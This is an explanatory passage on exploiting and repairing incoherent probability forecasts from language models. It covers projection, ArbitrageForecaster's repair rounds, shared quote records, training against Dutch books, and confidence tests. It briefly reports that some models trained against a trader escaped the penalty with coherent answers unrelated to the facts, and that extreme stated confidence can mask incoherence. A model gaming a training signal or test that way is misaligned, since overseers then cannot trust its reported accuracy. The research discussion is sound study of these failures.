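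The logical rule also has to be right, because a repair based on a wrong rule can create a Dutch book where none existed. Suppose the model gives two candidates 0.40 each and an independent 0.20, which is coherent. A program built on the false assumption that only the first two can win raises their prices to 0.50 each. The three prices now add to 1.20, so the adversary can sell all three contracts and keep at least 0.20.

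Kotawala used projection on forecasts assembled from several models. The method repeatedly projects the prices onto each component's own rules and onto the rules that link the components, until the prices satisfy all of them. This removed the contradictions apart from tiny numerical errors. The Brier score improved clearly on negations, conjunctions and events with several possible winners. On "A or B" questions the gain was only 0.0027 and could have been due to chance. Kotawala attributes this to a few questions that resolved in ways that broke the assumed rule. When that happens, projection can make forecasts worse.

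Kotawala also points out that the system can avoid projecting the assembled forecast by having every component answer every question coherently and averaging their answers, because an average of coherent sets of probabilities is itself coherent. With four components, this takes four times as many answers, and dividing the questions was meant to avoid that extra work.

All of this assumes that someone has given the program a list of how the questions are related. Projection can't correct probabilities that violate a relation missing from that list.

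### A forecaster that repairs its own answers

Paleka and colleagues built a system called ArbitrageForecaster. When someone asks about A, it writes its own group of questions linked by a chosen rule, such as A and "not A", and asks an ordinary forecaster each one. It then finds the coherent prices that would give an arbitrageur the largest sure profit against a logarithmic market maker, and returns the new price for A. For two wordings of the same question, this means averaging the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so answers of 0.70 and 0.40 both become 0.555.

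If the system applies several rules in a row, it gives the running answer more weight at each step, because that answer already reflects the earlier questions.

The repaired answers can still break the rule. Suppose the forecaster gives 0.50 to a question, 0.60 to a paraphrase of it and 0.70 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. When asked the original question, the system combines 0.50 and 0.60 and returns about 0.55. When asked the first paraphrase, it combines 0.60 and 0.70 and returns about 0.65. The two answers still differ by about 0.10 because the system built a different group for each question.

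Applying the procedure to its own output helps. Paleka and colleagues prove that the violation of the rule shrinks to zero over repeated rounds if the answers converge to values other than 0 and 1. But with all ten of their checks, one round takes 49 calls to a language model, and each further round multiplies this by 49. They estimated that even with the cheap GPT-4o-mini, one round would cost about two cents per question and four rounds about $2,500, so they tested only a few of the checks.

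The table shows the adversary's average sure profit on news questions, for GPT-4o-mini alone and after four rounds of repair. The column headings give the rule the system used for the repair.

| Tested on | No repair | Negation | Paraphrase | Negation and paraphrase | Expected evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
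| And | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Conditional | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| Double conditional | 0.084 | 0.136 | 0.079 | 0.115 | 0.044 |
| Average of all ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Repairing negations removed almost 90% of the profit on negations, but more than doubled it on conditionals and multiplied it almost sixfold on conjunctions. The forecasts also became less accurate. An adversary who moved from negations to conditionals would earn more from the repaired forecaster than from the original. Paleka and colleagues don't explain the side effect. GPT-4o-mini may give too little probability to the negations of complicated questions, in which case using these answers would raise the prices of those questions.

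The expected-evidence repair did much better. This rule compares the probability of A with its probabilities given B and given "not B", and the system applied it four times with new choices of B. The average profit fell on all ten checks and the Brier score improved. However, the share of negation groups that failed rose from 43% to 53%, so failures became more common but smaller on average.

Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method reliably improves results on the checks it uses, but doesn't reliably improve results on other checks or accuracy. That seems fair overall, although the expected-evidence result looks worth following up. Part of the benefit may come simply from thinking about more related questions. They suggest comparing the method with a model that reasons about the same questions before answering.

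### Keeping a record of past quotes

ArbitrageForecaster keeps no record of its earlier quotes, so it can quote two people different prices for the same question. An operator can fix this with a record of quotes shared across all conversations.

One approach is to ask for a set of related probabilities in a single prompt and save the answers, since models are far more coherent when related questions appear in the same prompt. This is easy for the 14 stock-return events, but an adversary can ask about an event outside the saved set, such as that stock's return combined with the weather in Oslo.

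The program can then calculate which prices for the new question would fit the record. Suppose it has quoted 0.50 for A and 0.60 for B given A. If someone asks about "A and B", the only safe price is 0.30. If the model answers 0.20, the program quotes 0.30 instead, so the adversary has no Dutch book. If someone asks about B alone, any price from 0.30 to 0.80 is safe, because B might never or always happen when A doesn't. If each past quote has a spread, the safe range comes from all the coherent probabilities that fit inside those spreads. Dragonevskiy also traces this calculation to Walley. As long as the record is coherent, the next question has at least one safe price.

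The order of the questions then matters. An adversary might first ask about A with a remark that raises the model's answer from 0.50 to 0.70. Because of the record, the program must then quote 0.30 for "not A", and the adversary buys it. If the true chance is 50%, they gain 0.20 per contract on average, though the record has removed their sure profit.

A forecaster should change its prices when it learns something, so the program eventually has to drop old quotes. If it drops them too slowly, customers can buy at outdated prices. But deleting a quote doesn't remove the risk of a sure loss over time, because a customer who bought before the news still holds the contract and can trade against the new price.

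The most expensive part is finding which quotes are related. If the program has 10,000 open quotes and asking a language model whether two questions are related costs a tenth of a cent, comparing a new question with every open quote costs $10. Checking it against every pair of open quotes, to find where rules such as the one for conjunctions apply, takes about 50 million comparisons and costs about $50,000.

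A program can search for questions with similar wording and compare only the closest matches. But the adversary writes the questions and can make related ones look different. "Will the prime minister resign by the end of June?" has few words in common with "Will the same person lead the government on 1 July as today?" If the program buys the first contract at 0.30 and the second at 0.85, someone who sells it both takes in 1.15 and normally pays out at most 1. If the prime minister resigns and is reappointed by 1 July, however, both contracts pay and the seller loses 0.85. A checker that misses the connection leaves the program open to this bet, while one that treats the connection as certain may enforce a rule that has exceptions.

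Enforcing false links would also do harm. In the Polymarket election study, only 13 of the 374 pairs that passed the automatic checks were genuine, so an operator who enforced all 374 would have distorted many sound prices.

Restricting what customers can ask is easier. If they can only combine events from a menu using "and", "or", "not" and "given", every question has an explicit logical form. The program still needs a record of how the events are related, but the operator can check this by hand because the menu is fixed. Customers lose the freedom to ask anything, which is one of the main attractions of a language model.

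Researchers tried to make models' beliefs consistent before they turned to betting prices. *Language Models with Rationality*, by Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, adds a layer to a language model. The layer builds a graph of the model's beliefs about a question and resolves the contradictions. A record of the prices a model has quoted extends this idea across many customers, but an adversary can choose which beliefs enter the record first.

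### Training for consistency

Training could reduce the contradictions at their source, leaving fewer for the other protections to catch. Dragonevskiy gives a reason why ordinary training on text won't be enough. A model that predicts its training text perfectly will give a claim a higher probability in the style of authors who assert it than in the style of authors who deny it. More text and larger models don't close this gap, because ordinary training rewards it. The training has to include a penalty for giving the same claim different probabilities in different contexts.

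Andrews proposes using the guaranteed profit as the penalty. A program generates events with known logical relations, gets the model's probabilities for them and calculates the best Dutch book. Nobody has to label answers or wait for the events to resolve. Andrews and Sarkar add that an exact calculation may give a steadier training signal than a second model trained to grade the answers. The penalty needs to be combined with a reward for accuracy, because a model can also avoid the penalty by giving coherent answers unrelated to the facts, as happened in some of the experiments that trained a model against a trader.

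*Rethinking LLM Confidence* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) trained a model in much this way. Its method, Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation, penalises the Dutch books that the model's answers allow on four types of question group. The method improved coherence more than training on the Brier score did, including on questions unlike those in the training set. This is encouraging, because ArbitrageForecaster's gains often failed to carry over. But an adversary can use other types of group, so the trained model would still need to be tested by someone searching for them.

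Other training methods target different contradictions. Andrews describes work by Kim and colleagues (2026), who trained models so that today's prediction would be closer to the average of later ones. This property protects a forecaster from sure losses over time. Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate a program that applies Bayes' theorem correctly, and the improvement carried over to new tasks.

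A program that trades also makes choices, and these can be exploitable even if its probabilities are coherent. Andrews reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) showed that inconsistent preferences in language models allow money pumps as well as Dutch books. Suppose a trading agent prefers contract X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, and will pay a cent for each swap to a contract it prefers. If it starts with X, someone can offer it Z, then Y, then X again, leaving it with its original contract and three cents poorer. Correcting its probabilities wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because the fault is in how it ranks its options. Chadwick and colleagues also proposed repairs for these vulnerabilities.

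An operator who trains for consistency also needs a test that a model can't pass just by reporting extreme confidence. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), Matta, Naphade and Zou measured a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's confidence in its answers to factual questions. Some questions took two steps, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. Knowing the director's name makes the question easier, so the model's confidence shouldn't fall when it is given the name.

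When the model stated its confidence as a number, it broke this rule on only 4.9% of questions, but it gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 1, which leaves little room for a violation. When the researchers instead asked each question 16 times and measured confidence as the share of matching answers, the model broke the rule 31% of the time. The sampled answers may not reflect the model's beliefs exactly, but they show that the 4.9% rate didn't prove the model was coherent.

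In a test on a small Llama model, step-by-step reasoning reduced the average error on the rule for two-step questions by 41%, from 0.244 to 0.144. The average difference between the model's answers to two wordings of the same question hardly changed, falling from 0.498 to 0.488. An adversary facing that model could avoid the two-step questions and reword an easy one instead.
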